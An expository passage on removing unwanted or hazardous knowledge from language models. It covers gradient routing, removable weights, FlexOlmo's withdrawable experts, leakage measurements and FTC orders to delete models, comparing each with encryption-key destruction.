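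Gradient routing can work better than filtering because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. If a forest story is unlabeled, a filter leaves it in the training data, and the model learns from it like any other text. With routing, the chosen neurons have already learned to predict text about forests from the labeled stories, so they help to predict the unlabeled one, which leaves less error for the other neurons to learn from. In another model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one position in the network's activations, and that position also became associated with Oregon, Colorado and Sacramento.

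Cloud and colleagues then routed 20 words related to virology in a model with 700 million weights. Deleting the chosen neurons worsened the model's predictions more on ordinary text than on virology papers, so they repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text. They then retrained it on two virology papers and recorded its best result. Its average loss on virology was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text. This means the model gave the right next token about 17% less probability on virology and about 3% less on ordinary text. The difference suggests that routing worked, but a 17% reduction is far from a complete loss of virology knowledge.

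Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by blocking the changes to the weights themselves, in every layer. They also trained the rest of the network to manage without the removable weights:

| Training text | Weights used for prediction | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as unwanted | All | Removable ones only |
| Labeled as wanted | All except the removable ones | All except the removable ones |
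| Unlabeled | All | All |

The developer removes the subject by setting the removable weights to zero. The researchers tested this on biology, using a model with 254 million weights that they had trained on English Wikipedia. They set aside one of the 32 attention heads (units that relate words to one another) in each layer and 64 of the 4,096 ordinary neurons.

They then measured how much biology text each model needed to relearn the subject as well as a model trained on everything.

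| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Removable weights | 92 million |

The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the last two models had to see about two thirds of that amount again. However, the removable-weight model was slightly worse at general text, which may have slowed its relearning. In the later stages, it relearned at much the same pace as a biology-filtered model that was equally weak at general text. The method's advantage over filtering therefore lies more in what the model keeps than in its resistance to relearning. The model could learn from the medical and chemical articles that the stricter filter discarded, while picking up less biology from them than the model trained with the weaker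 filter did. Training needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

These results all come from very small models, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. They expect the method to be vulnerable, as filtering is, to users who supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

### Modules that belong to one dataset

Many large language models already have separable parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) used this design to let organizations contribute to a model without sharing their data and later withdraw their contributions.

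The method starts with a model trained on public text. Each data owner gets a copy, adds an expert and trains only that expert and its entry in the router. Everything else stays frozen, including the attention layers that all the experts share. The public expert serves as a common reference so experts trained separately can work together. The experts are then combined into one model, and any of them can later be removed by deleting it and its router entry.

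The shared weights never change in response to an owner's data, so they can't absorb anything from it. Shi and colleagues can therefore guarantee complete removal by design, without a relearning test. The exception is an optional last step that retrains all the router entries together on public documents resembling each owner's private data. The choice of documents depends on the private data, so a developer who wants an exact guarantee should skip this step or repeat it after a withdrawal.

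Averaged over 31 tests, the assembled model did 41% better than the public one in relative terms, and 10.1% better than earlier ways of combining separately trained models. One drawback is its size. The largest version has 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion are used for each token. Another is that an owner can withdraw only a whole expert. To remove one document, the owner has to retrain the whole expert, unless the training saved intermediate states as SISA does.

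*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to hazardous knowledge that a mixture-of-experts model has already learned. Hazardous text trains only a set of removable experts. These are switched off for general text, which trains only the original experts, so the hazardous knowledge in the original experts should decay from lack of use. The shared weights are frozen, as in FlexOlmo, but here they have already trained on the hazardous text, whereas FlexOlmo's were frozen before anyone's private data arrived. Freezing therefore preserves whatever they learned from the hazardous text, and only testing can show whether an attacker could use it.

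### Strength in bits and leakage in tokens

Engineers can work out the strength of an encryption key before anyone stores a file, because it depends on the key's length, the algorithm and the quality of the random numbers. They can't predict how well removing part of a network will remove the knowledge it was trained on, except in designs like SISA and FlexOlmo, which keep the data away from all other weights. In other designs, the result depends on how well training kept that knowledge out of the shared weights, which developers have to measure after training.

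Shilov and colleagues found a useful way to do so. They trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, and deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabeled. After removing the Spanish weights, they compared the model's remaining Spanish with that of ordinary models trained on all the English and a known amount of Spanish. It matched one that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, although its own training had included 144 million unlabeled ones. The leakage was therefore

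$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007.$$

By the same measure, a filter that missed this text would have a leakage of 1. In the 64-million-weight model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when the researchers labeled at least 60% of the Spanish. Larger models had lower leakage, across sizes from 8 million to 64 million weights.

This trend is encouraging, but a leakage rate is much weaker than a number of bits. If a large training set contained a billion unlabeled tokens on a dangerous subject, a rate of 0.007 would still be equivalent to training on seven million. The rate is also an average over a whole language, so one memorized phone number could leak completely and hardly change it.

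An outsider can also recover more after a module is removed than after a key is destroyed. If a file was encrypted with a strong cipher, knowing about its subject doesn't help anyone decrypt it without the key. A network without its biology module retains knowledge of chemistry, and more training can restore the biology. Even FlexOlmo's guarantee covers a dataset rather than the facts in it, which may also appear in the public training text.

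### Copies and saved versions

Destroying a key is useless if a backup holds a copy, and the same is true of deleting any removable part of a model. SISA relies on saved weights, with up to 1,000 sets in the tests that used 20 shards of 50 slices. After a removal request, retraining takes less compute because it can start from weights saved before the record's slice was added. The later sets were trained on the record, so the company must delete them.

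The more copies an organization has, the harder it is to erase them all. If it has 20 copies and an independent 2% chance of overlooking each, the chance that at least one survives is $1-0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. Copies of a model may include training checkpoints, backups, and the versions on servers that handle user requests.

Shilov and colleagues suggest deliberately keeping a copy of the complete model for trusted users, such as biosecurity researchers, and giving everyone else the version without the removable weights. This is a sensible use of one training run, but the developer then has to guard those weights as carefully as an encryption key. A thief could use the complete model on its own, whereas a stolen key is only useful with the encrypted drive.

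If an organization withdraws its expert from a published FlexOlmo model, later versions can leave it out, but anyone who has downloaded the old files can keep using it.

### Orders to delete whole models

Deleting the entire model avoids having to find the unwanted knowledge in it, and regulators have sometimes required this. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos and videos. The agency had accused the company of misleading people about its use of face recognition and of keeping photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

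An FTC order from December 2023 dealt more directly with copies. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The order required the company to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to delete theirs.

Like NIST's certificate for an erased drive, a sworn statement can be honest but wrong, because an employee may overlook a checkpoint. It is also hard to say which networks a deletion order covers. The Everalbum order covered models developed even partly with the users' data, which could arguably include a student network trained only on the old model's answers. A search for copies of the old files would not find the student, because none of its weights came from the original.

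A company that has kept the weights encrypted from the start can delete them by destroying the key. But running a model requires decrypted weights, and destroying the key does not delete any decrypted copy that a server has saved to disk.
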